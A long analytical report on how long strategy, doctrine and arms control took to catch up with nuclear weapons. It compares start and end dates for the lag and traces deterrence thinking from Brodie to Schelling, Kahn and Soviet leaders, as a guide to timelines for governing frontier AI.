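# How long strategy and governance take to catch up with a transformative technology

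## What counts as settled, and how the wait is measured

Powerful new technologies tend to arrive before the strategy, law and diplomacy for dealing with them. Historians and political scientists have studied this delay most closely for nuclear weapons. The United States had a working bomb in 1945 and then spent decades, first alone and later in competition with the Soviet Union, learning what the weapon meant for war and what the two countries could agree about it. Strategy and governance also lagged behind military aircraft, poison gas and computer networks. The delay is being discussed again because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and people often look to the nuclear record to estimate how long governments have to prepare.

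Two published estimates of the wait differ. The political scientist Robert Axelrod said in 2015 that doctrine lags technology, and that the basics of nuclear strategy took 15 years. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, looked at diplomacy instead. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) wrote that American and Soviet views on the dangers of the arms race developed separately, and that more than two decades passed before they led to formal cooperation. He changed this to "about two decades" in a 2017 column for Project Syndicate and kept that figure in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye 2022). His essay on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center measures the wait from the bombing of Japan to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which confined nuclear tests to underground sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop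 more countries from getting the bomb. Those treaties date from 1963 and 1968, so the waits were 18 and 23 years, or about two decades.

Axelrod and Nye can both be right, because they chose different end dates. A lag is the time from a stated start date for the technology to a stated end date for an idea, a doctrine or an agreement. Fifteen years after 1945 is 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on threats and bargaining that became a standard text of nuclear strategy. The test ban came three years later. Axelrod used the word "doctrine", but the basics of a strategy are closer to a set of ideas than to an army's official plans.

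### Three end points and a test for "settled"

A strategic concept is an idea about how a technology changes what states can threaten, defend or gain. The best-known example is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. One scholar can produce a concept, and it is usually dated by its publication. Doctrine is the official version of such ideas. It guides an armed force's plans, weapons and training, so a large organisation has to accept it and spend money on it. An agreement or a law needs the consent of a legislature or of a rival state, whose interests may be quite different. Agreements and laws, together with agencies and accepted practices, make up a governance framework, which controls how people build and use the technology.

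In the nuclear case, the concept took one year, but there was still no doctrine to match it after fifteen. *The Absolute Weapon*, by Bernard Brodie and his co-authors, concluded in 1946 that having more bombs would not guarantee an advantage, that deterring war was the only rational military policy, and that retaliatory forces had to survive an attack. Nye notes that France and China still base their nuclear strategies on these propositions. Yet the American war plan of 1960 provided for a massive strike on the Soviet Union and China together, which is hard to reconcile with a policy meant only to prevent war.

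The wait for laws similarly depends on which law is counted. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, so the first domestic framework also took about a year. The first treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict testing took 18 years. Someone could therefore cite real documents to claim that "governance" of nuclear weapons took either one year or two decades.

Some writers measure the wait to an end point that no document can date. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), concludes from nuclear history that it can take "decades to establish peaceful stability". That may well be true, but two careful historians could date the start of that stability twenty years apart.

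This report counts an idea, doctrine or agreement as settled when the main actors use it without reopening debate about its basics, when they have built it into plans or law, and when it has survived a crisis or a change of government. This is a working definition for comparing cases, not an established term.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is a good case for checking that definition. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from an American defence research organisation, the moratorium took hold after seven months and many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Counting it as the first agreement would give a wait of 13 years. It outlasted a change of American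 president, but it was never settled, because no treaty backed it and one of the main actors abandoned it. The 1963 treaty was settled, because it legally bound its parties and survived changes of leadership in both Washington and Moscow within about a year.

A settled concept can still be wrong. Nobody has fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so strategists have had very little to check their ideas against. Nye recalls an argument over war plans in which Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the early 1960s, told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." A concept can pass every part of the test because it suits the people who use it, or because nothing has yet happened to refute it.

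### The weapons in brief

The choice of a start date depends on a few technical facts. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the effect in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected much lighter elements. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch quickly worked out a physical explanation, published in February 1939. A nucleus that splits also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction keeps going if each fission yields enough neutrons to make up for those that escape or are absorbed, and by March 1939 experimenters in Paris and New York had measured high enough yields.

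An explosion needs nearly pure material that splits easily. The two such materials are uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, which is made by a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 5 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Separating that much from natural uranium was a huge industrial job, and at first planners assumed that bombs would stay scarce and that only cities were worth using them on.

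A hydrogen bomb works by fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The heat of a fission explosion sets off the fusion, which makes the bomb far more powerful than one that uses fission alone, according to La Radioactivité's *Atomic and thermonuclear bombs*. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the blast at 10.4 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of an early atomic bomb.

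Nye argues that hydrogen bombs mattered less for the size of their explosions than for making it possible to pack great destructive power into a small warhead. Small warheads could be fitted on intercontinental missiles, which cut the time for a response to less than an hour. From then on each side had to worry that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons on the ground. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for aiming at an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. The defense against it is a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, for instance from submarines that the attacker cannot find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that if the weapons of both countries can survive a first strike, retaliation is nearly certain,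 and neither has a reason to launch a large attack.

### The arithmetic

Those facts give four plausible start dates: the discovery of fission in 1938, the first test in 1945, the first Soviet test in 1949 and the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The end dates in the table are those of two books and three agreements, the last of which set the first American-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972. Each cell is the end year minus the start year.

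| Start of the clock | Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon*, 1946 | Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | First strategic arms limits, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1938 | 8 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| First test, 1945 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | −3 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | −6 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 20 |

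Axelrod's 15 years and Nye's two decades are both measured from 1945. Depending on the start date, the test ban took anywhere from 11 to 25 years. Across all three agreements the range is 11 to 34 years, so an advocate could use accurate dates to argue either that governments are quick or that they are hopelessly slow.

The best date to count from depends on the purpose. Counting from 1938 measures the time since anyone could have begun to think about the problem. A few people did begin at once, including the physicist Leo Szilard, who was campaigning in January 1939 to keep fission research secret. But many of his colleagues thought a practical use was doubtful or far away. The American government's first budget for chain-reaction research, late in 1939, was $6,000, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear fission discovered*. Counting from 1938 also includes more than six years in which there was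 no bomb and, for most of that time, work on one was secret.

The wait is usually measured from 1945, which is also where *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) begins its modern era of controls on technology. That start makes sense for ideas, since any strategist could read about the weapon in a newspaper from August 1945. It makes less sense for agreements between rivals, because there was only one nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949. The United States did propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, but as Nye tells it, the Soviet Union did not want to lock itself into technological inferiority. The 14 years from the Soviet test to the test ban are a better measure of how long rivals with the same weapon take to reach a deal about it. Which row applies to AI depends partly on whether one country has a comparable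 lead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks that the United States is now entering something like its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

The count could also reasonably start in 1952, with the first hydrogen bomb test. Winston Churchill said in 1955 that the atomic bomb had not carried mankind beyond the scope of human control, but that with the hydrogen bomb "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionized". On this view, the treaties of the 1960s were a response to a technology barely a decade old, and the atomic bomb was its forerunner. But the same reasoning could justify later and later start dates for any technology that keeps improving, and each later date makes the institutions look faster.

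Brodie's column contains negative numbers because he and his colleagues described deterrence by retaliation three years before the United States had a nuclear-armed opponent to deter. Ideas can precede the technology, but a treaty limiting the two sides' arsenals could not have been ratified before both sides had arsenals.

Ideas also have the least certain end dates, because a concept has no signing date. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits a framework of deterrence with averting war between superpowers for 70 years, which puts its beginning in the mid-1950s. The Foundation for American Innovation dates mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, from the late 1950s. Ferguson singles out 1957, when Henry Kissinger published a book on the central weakness of American policy,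 which was that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because it was so dangerous to carry out.

By the test for "settled", all of these are too early. The United States and the Soviet Union first came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, 17 years after the first test. Nye, following Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy, holds that deterrence worked in that crisis because a few Soviet bombs were enough to restrain the United States, which had far more. But the argument about how many weapons deterrence required, and what to aim them at, went on for decades. In 1976 a group around the former official Paul Nitze was still warning of American weakness, when the country had tens of thousands of warheads. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that a nuclear war cannot be won until 1985, after 40 years, though Nye thinks the taboo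 on using the weapons was firm long before. Seventeen years seems the fairer figure for the core idea that neither side could expect to gain by attacking, but even 40 may be too few for the questions of the forces' size and targets.

Some choices of date are wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper that its author labels preliminary and wrote with AI assistance, argues that AI leaves less time for agreement than earlier weapons did. It gives the time between "emergence and arms control" as 1925 to 1993 for chemical weapons and 1942 to 1968 for nuclear ones. The 1993 date is sound, because states signed a convention that year banning chemical weapons altogether. But 1925 is the year of the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against the use of poison gas in war, and armies had been using gas on a large scale since 1915. The 68 years therefore run from one agreement to another.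 Counting from 1915, it took ten years to get a ban on use and 78 to get a ban on possession.

Dasdan does not explain why the nuclear interval starts in 1942. The date may refer to the creation of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in August of that year. If so, the nuclear interval begins with a research programme, while the chemical one begins with a treaty. The paper then compares both intervals with a forecast of when AI will reach human level, which dates the technology rather than any agreement about it. These intervals therefore cannot show that AI will leave less time for agreement, although it may.

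### What the subtraction leaves out

The table's twenty numbers all come from one history. If the Cuban crisis had come in 1958, or not at all, whole columns might look different, and there is no way to test this. Other technologies add cases, but only a handful resemble nuclear weapons in the stakes or in the small number of states involved. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the debate over nuclear parallels for AI as sometimes "too narrow or overly selective", and some selection is hard to avoid with so few cases.

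The end dates also depend on hindsight. *The Absolute Weapon* looks like a milestone because so many later strategists came to agree with it. In 1946 it was one argument among several, and the historian Ernest May called American nuclear strategy in the first five years after the war "chaotic". People living through such a period cannot tell which current book will later mark the end of the wait. The 1946 figure therefore measures how soon a good idea existed, but is little guide to how soon a government could have known to rely on it.

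A list of completed agreements leaves out the waits that have not ended, so it makes the typical wait look shorter than it was and agreement look more certain. Governments have wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, since the 1950s, and they opened a treaty for signature in 1996. The United States has not ratified it, and it is still not in force 81 years after the first nuclear explosion, so there is no lag to enter in a table.

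Even finished frameworks can be dissolved or abandoned. In Nye's account, the civilian commission of 1946 and the congressional committee that supervised it grew close to the industry they were meant to watch, and both were gone by the late 1970s. In 2019, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had eliminated a whole class of missiles. According to FIIA, in 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, and pulled out of the comprehensive test ban. The time an agreement lasted should therefore be reported alongside the time it took to reach. The moratorium of 1958 lasted nearly three years, and the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 lasted about 32.

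## How the ideas of nuclear deterrence were worked out, 1945–1961

Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist who had just joined Yale University, wrote the first study of what the atomic bomb meant for war within months of Hiroshima. "The Atomic Bomb and American Security" came out in the autumn of 1945 as an occasional paper of Yale's institute for international studies. Brodie recalled in the 1970s, in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, that few other civilians were interested in military strategy at the time. He expanded the paper into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). A draft of the book was circulating privately by February 1946, and one surviving copy is marked as the property of General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff. The argument had therefore reached him about eight months after the first nuclear test, though he may not have read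 it.

### Averting war becomes the purpose

Many of the physicists who built the bomb thought it favored the aggressor. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, called surprise and terror intrinsic to it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A country that destroys its rival's cities gains little if it loses its own a few hours or days later. The retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or a belief in one, would be enough to make victory not worth the losses. This reasoning led to the book's conclusions that armed forces now existed to avert war and that a lead in bombs would matter little.

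Deterrence depended on the victim of an attack still being able to retaliate. Brodie wanted to spread the retaliatory force over many widely separated military reservations, with the bombs and their carriers underground where possible. The force would have its own communications, and its commander could act alone once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country. Brodie saw no public sign that American officers were thinking this way. They still planned for a small peacetime army that would expand after war broke out, although the factories needed for the expansion were in the cities the enemy would destroy first.

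Brodie did not calculate how much of such a force would survive. He doubted that the bomb would protect weaker countries. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other people's horror of war, and Brodie thought the atomic bomb might encourage the same kind of blackmail.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

By the early 1950s the Soviet Union had the bomb and the United States had fought a costly war in Korea. The Eisenhower administration wanted to protect distant countries without paying for an army as large as the Soviet one. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*, its solution was to invest in nuclear weapons and announce that the United States would answer communist aggression by means of its own choosing. John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state, compared the policy to the way towns deter burglars through the likelihood of punishment, which is cheaper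 than posting a guard at every house. When Dulles presented the policy to the Council on Foreign Relations in January 1954, it met what *Massive Retaliation* (1972) calls "a veritable hornet's nest of criticism".

The most influential critic was William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton. In "The Requirements of Deterrence", written later in 1954, he argued that a threat works only if the opponent believes the country making it is both able and willing to carry it out. Willingness depends on how much harm the country would suffer as a result. Once Soviet aircraft could bomb American cities, an all-out attack on the Soviet Union over a minor invasion in Asia would bring the United States far more harm than losing the territory would. Soviet leaders could work this out, and they had also seen the United States fight in Korea without using atomic bombs. If an opponent defied the threat,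 the president would have to choose between a catastrophe and a retreat. Dulles's comparison failed because the Soviet Union, unlike a burglar facing the police, could retaliate with enormous destruction.

Kaufmann wanted punishments in proportion to the offense, which meant paying for troops who could fight limited wars. He explained why an enormous threat might fail to stop a small attack, but not how two nuclear powers would keep a limited war limited. Nor did he explain how to defend Western Europe, where the United States and its allies had far fewer troops than the Soviet Union. He also assumed that American bombers would survive a Soviet attack.

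### The bomber bases

In the summer of 1951 the Air Force asked RAND, a California research organization that worked largely for it, to study a question about airfields. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the small team that studied it. The main American bomber of the mid-1950s, the B-47, had a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles, and its targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions, on American bases in peacetime and move them overseas when war began.

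In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared this plan with several others and counted the enemy's ability to destroy the bases as part of each plan's cost. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight for both sides' bombers. They estimated that a surprise attack committing 120 atomic bombs against the American bomber force could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on bases in the United States. With enough warning to evacuate the aircraft, losses would fall below 20 percent, but many of the bases lay too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning. The overseas bases were more vulnerable because evacuation was hardly feasible and five-sixths of them stood within 100 miles of the sea, from which submarines could launch missiles at them.

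Wohlstetter and his colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only briefly, to refuel. Refueling in the air on every mission would have avoided the overseas bases but cost more than three times as much. They also wanted a radar alarm that would automatically trigger the bombers' evacuation at a lower threshold than a national alert, since sending bombers into the air did not commit anyone to war.

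Brodie had written that the retaliatory force must survive. The RAND team showed that the actual force, on its actual airfields, probably would not.

### Hydrogen bombs and missiles change the sum

In February 1954, two months before the full report on bases, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned or recommended for the 1950s, including their own proposals, would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Their proposals relied on having time to fly the bombers away.

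Bombs had also become more powerful. The attacks in the 1954 study used 40-kiloton bombs, each with a blast equal to 40,000 tons of TNT. For a Soviet attack around 1960, RAND assumed bombs of about one megaton, 25 times as powerful. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so the larger bomb wrecks aircraft out to about three times the distance, over an area eight to nine times as large. RAND estimated that it would destroy unprotected bombers within a radius of more than four nautical miles, so parking them at opposite ends of an airfield no longer helped.

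RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) tested the force planned for 1961 in map exercises. In one exercise, 500 Soviet bombers crossed the radar line in the far north an average of more than four hours before reaching their targets, yet only 12 percent of the American bombers took off ready for combat. The analysts regarded this as a favorable case for the United States, because by 1961 Soviet bombers would have the range to fly around the radar line and attack by way of Mexico.

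Buying more bombers without protecting them would invite the attack they were meant to prevent, because an enemy could win by striking first, and only by striking first. RAND instead proposed some fifty measures to improve warning, shelter and recovery after an attack. These would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense, a share RAND thought vital at every force size it examined.

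### Striking second

Wohlstetter's group eventually decided that the most cost-effective way to protect bombers was to give each one its own concrete shelter, slightly below ground. The Air Force rejected the idea. According to Brodie, its officers associated concrete with too much concern for defense and with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army had bypassed in 1940. Wohlstetter then made his case to the public.

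Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. He attributed that belief to Winston Churchill, George Kennan, Henry Kissinger and almost everyone else who wrote on the subject. He argued that counting each side's bombers and missiles measures its ability to strike first, while deterrence depends on its ability to strike back with whatever survives an attack. A force deters only if it is safe and affordable to operate in peacetime, can survive the attack and can still receive the order to retaliate. It must also have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, penetrate the enemy's air defenses and destroy targets that may have shelters.

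The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving an attack by that enemy would be about one in a million.

The effect of protection is easier to see in an invented example with smaller numbers. Suppose a country has 200 bombers, ten on each of 20 bases. The enemy fires 40 missiles, two at each base, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying its base and everything on it. A base survives only if both missiles fail, which has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of happening. On average, 18 bombers are left. The chance that no base survives is about 15 percent (0.91 to the 20th power), and those odds might tempt an attacker in a bad enough crisis.

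If each bomber is instead kept in its own shelter, far enough from the others, one missile can destroy only one aircraft. With the same 70 percent chance that each missile destroys its target, forty missiles destroy 28 bombers on average and leave 172. Even if every missile works, 160 survive. To have 172 bombers left on the original 20 bases, the country would have had to start with about 1,900. To cut the sheltered force to 18, the enemy would need 400 missiles instead of forty.

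Dispersal alone was not enough, because the attacker could keep buying missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that a $16 million missile might destroy an unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for unreliable and inaccurate missiles, he put the attacker's cost advantage at at least ten to one. He was therefore interested in shelters and in Polaris, a missile that the Navy would hide in submarines, though he worried that orders might not reach a submarine in wartime.

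Brodie and Wohlstetter disagreed about whether 18 surviving bombers would be enough, a question the example leaves out. If each carried a hydrogen bomb and got through, they could destroy 18 cities. Wohlstetter doubted they would get through. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered, so its leaders might attack if they thought they could keep their losses well below that and if the alternative looked worse, such as a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American attack. Brodie never accepted that the balance was "delicate". He thought leaders shrink from monumental risks, however the calculations come out, and that a nuclear attack would follow a political crisis, which would give warning.

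The argument remains unsettled because nobody launched the attack. In September 1961 American intelligence, working largely from satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The force that Wohlstetter feared did not exist by the time he had expected it. He had made clear that the danger depended on what both sides chose to build, but the estimated Soviet force was still much less frightening than the one his readers had in mind.

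Not everyone who accepted Wohlstetter's argument drew his conclusion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 comment on his article of the same name, agreed that what matters is the force that would survive an attack, but called for strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal". The bomber force's supporters could use his argument to ask for more bombers.

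### Threats, chance and fear of surprise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling, who had worked at RAND before going to Harvard, returned to Kaufmann's problem of how a country can credibly threaten to do something it would be mad to do. One solution is commitment, which means deliberately giving up the freedom to back down. American soldiers in Europe could not have stopped a full-scale Soviet invasion, but it would have killed many of them, and no president could then easily have stayed out of the war.

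Schelling's other solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can enter a confrontation that might escalate to nuclear war through accident, panic or misjudgment, and leave the opponent to decide whether to go on. It does not have to threaten to start the war on purpose. In the simplest model, the opponent gains *G* by pressing ahead if no war follows and loses *L* if one does. On average, the opponent loses by pressing ahead when the probability of war is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *G*, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough to deter, and a threat to run that risk is far easier to believe than a threat of certain mutual destruction.

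This explained how nuclear threats could work between countries that both wanted to avoid war. But both sides can raise the risk of war, so the more reckless government may win, and nobody in a real crisis knows how high that risk is.

Schelling also gave a clearer account of why surprise attacks are dangerous. In his example, a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Two countries with vulnerable weapons are in a similar position, since the one that waits may lose its forces. Protecting the weapons removes the reason to hurry. The United States was therefore safer if Soviet weapons could survive an American attack, because Moscow would then have less reason to fire early in a crisis. By the same logic, which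 many people found perverse and some still do, a missile accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles can make its owner less safe, whereas a missile in a submarine that can hit only cities may calm both sides.

Accidental war had received little public analysis by 1960. Schelling (1960) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that novelists had been "more explicit in public print than the analysts" about it.

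### If deterrence fails

Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, asked what would happen if deterrence failed. He had spent eleven years at RAND studying the relationship between weapons and strategy and had advised the government on civil defense. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he insisted that a war that killed 20 million Americans was a different outcome from one that killed 100 million, and that preparation could determine which occurred. Critics were appalled that he could discuss such numbers calmly. Kahn thought that refusing to discuss them would leave the country not knowing what to do if war came.

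Kahn also pointed out that "deterrence" covered several tasks. Preventing a direct attack on the United States required forces that could survive one and retaliate. Preventing an invasion of Western Europe was harder, because the United States would have to be willing to use nuclear weapons first and then survive the Soviet retaliation. For that, Kahn wanted civil defense and weapons that could destroy much of the Soviet force on the ground. Smaller provocations called for smaller responses. He imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if the Soviet Union attacked. It would be a cheap and nearly perfect deterrent, but no sane person would build it, so a policy could not aim at deterrence alone.

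Kahn's and Schelling's ideas conflicted because weapons that could destroy the Soviet force would limit the damage if war came, but would also give Soviet leaders a reason to fire before they lost that force. Supporters of "minimum" deterrence wanted only enough protected missiles to retaliate against cities. RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* rejected this, arguing that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not by themselves guarantee enough destruction to deter an attack in the 1960s. In 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* still listed the choice between counterforce and a limited deterrent among the main subjects of debate.

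### Arms control without disarmament

In 1946 most proposals for dealing with the bomb aimed to abolish it or put it under international control. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, pointed out that no higher power could force states to give up their bombs, and that the more states kept a promise to do so, the more a state that secretly broke it would gain. Brodie therefore wanted safeguards that were almost 100 percent effective, which nobody knew how to provide.

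Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, largely avoided this problem in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which grew out of a summer study the year before. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament was only one method, and sometimes a bad one. A few hidden missiles would allow a successful first strike if both sides had cut their forces to a handful, but would matter little if both had large protected forces. In the example above, ten extra missiles would destroy seven more of the sheltered bombers and leave 165, so inspectors could miss some cheating without disaster.

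Enemies could also cooperate without a treaty. They might communicate more reliably in a crisis, or give up a threatening weapon, expecting the other side to do the same. Within a few years governments began to use these ideas in agreements.

The theory left the populations of both countries as hostages, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would want stability once it understood the logic. Brodie was less impressed than most. Looking back, he thought that arms control agreements usually could not improve security and were more useful for saving both sides from wasteful spending.

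### What Soviet leaders and officers thought

Soviet thinking started later because Stalin did not allow open debate. His official theory of war, from 1942, held that "permanently operating factors" such as the morale of the army and the stability of the home front decided wars, and that surprise brought only a temporary advantage. The theory suited Stalin, whose army had survived a surprise attack in 1941, but it applied less well to hydrogen bombs. Officers could not say so until after his death in March 1953.

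Soviet strategists moved quickly after that. In 1955 Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov wrote in a restricted military journal that a surprise nuclear attack could be decisive, and that Soviet forces had to be ready to strike first if they saw one coming. He was proposing to act on the same reasoning as the armed homeowner in Schelling's 1960 book.

Soviet political leaders were meanwhile beginning to doubt that a nuclear war would be worth winning. In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the head of the government, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. His colleagues made him retract this, since Communist doctrine held that only capitalism would perish. That spring Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, and several other physicists warned the leadership that a war with hydrogen bombs could threaten all life on Earth. Nikita Khrushchev, who pushed Malenkov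 aside, adopted a softer version of the idea in 1956, when he declared that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet that the country was so large, and could disperse and hide its missiles so well, that some would always survive a surprise attack and could be used to strike back.

That is a fair description of a second-strike capability, although Khrushchev had very few intercontinental missiles and good reason to bluff. By 1960, Soviet leaders had reached two of the main American conclusions through their own reasoning. They had not accepted that each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack, and Soviet officers kept planning to fight and win a nuclear war.

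### Why it took so long

A handful of people at RAND needed only about two years to show that the bomber force was vulnerable. RAND began its study of bases in 1951 and finished the first phase in 1953. But nobody had asked RAND the question until five years after *The Absolute Weapon* was published, and the public did not get a clear account of the answer until more than five years after the work was finished.

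Work on nuclear deterrence started late because the United States had no nuclear-armed opponent until 1949, and for some years after that the Soviet Union could not deliver many bombs. Brodie called these years a period of grace. Hydrogen bombs and missiles then changed the problem while people were still working on it, and the defenses that suited 1953 would not work in 1960.

Secrecy caused much of the later delay. RAND's 1956 report cited six earlier studies of the bomber force's vulnerability, all written in 1953 or 1954 and several of them top secret. Outsiders had to guess, including Patrick Blackett, a British physicist with a Nobel Prize and wartime experience of military analysis. In a 1956 book, he thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb would fit on an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter pointed out that this was wrong and that the error undermined Blackett's calculations about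 the balance between the two sides. Secrecy excluded or misled very able people, so most of the work fell to a small circle that included Brodie, Kaufmann, Wohlstetter, Schelling and Kahn, who all worked at RAND at some time in the 1950s.

People with access to the secrets had no nuclear war to learn from, so they used war games. RAND found that some games, even at the highest levels, were falsely reassuring. The organizers assumed in advance how much warning there would be, and often had the Soviet attackers fly straight into the American defenses. The United States would suffer terribly in such a game but still launch a devastating counterattack, which the players took as proof that deterrence worked.

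Brodie also blamed the military, which he said used ideas about nuclear weapons but produced hardly any. Officers saw deterrence as a by-product of being ready to fight. Brodie was partly right, but he was a civilian strategist judging his profession's rivals, and the Air Force had commissioned the study of bases.

### Was it fifteen years or one?

Brodie later thought that the debates after 1946 had been mostly about spending, and that any reflective observer at the time would have found his main points more or less self-evident. He has a good case, because his 1946 chapter contains most of the principles later writers relied on. It even describes how, once a war had begun, each side could strike first for fear that the other was about to use the bomb, a fear Schelling made famous fourteen years later.

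But these points were probably not self-evident, since so many people missed one of them. According to Wohlstetter, most leading writers in 1958 believed that both sides' bombs would deter war and had forgotten that the bombs first had to be able to survive an attack. Brodie had stated that condition but had not worked out whether any real force met it, and the calculation turned out to matter a great deal. Other ideas were more than refinements, because Brodie's chapter contains nothing like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance or the proposal that enemies should help keep each other's weapons safe.

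Strategists therefore took about a year to work out the central principle. They took eight years, until 1953, to discover that the American force did not satisfy it, and 15 or 16 to produce the theories of bargaining and arms control. Robert Axelrod's estimate of 15 years is roughly right for the whole body of ideas but much too long for the central principle. Even the 15 years partly reflect when the weapons arrived, since the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, little more than a year before Wohlstetter's article.

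## How nuclear ideas entered war plans and weapon controls

Officers and officials took from a few months to more than twenty years to act on the early ideas about nuclear weapons. They moved fastest when an idea suited the organization that had to carry it out.

### Who holds the bomb

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in running atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a civilian alternative. President Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Five civilian commissioners took over the laboratories, the factories and the bombs, and the armed forces could have a bomb only if the president ordered its transfer. When defense officials asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused because he did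 not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

Civilian custody lasted only a few years. Early bombs had a removable core of uranium or plutonium, which the commission could store separately. Truman sent nine complete bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War. The stockpile grew from about 50 weapons in 1948 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and designers began sealing the core inside the weapon so that crews could use it at short notice. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the armed forces held most of the weapons. The decision to use them still belonged to the president, but little physically stopped an officer from acting without him. Eisenhower had also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. *Rethinking the Bomb*, a 2019 essay by the historian Francis Gavin, lists this practice among the American choices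 that deterrence theorists would struggle to explain.

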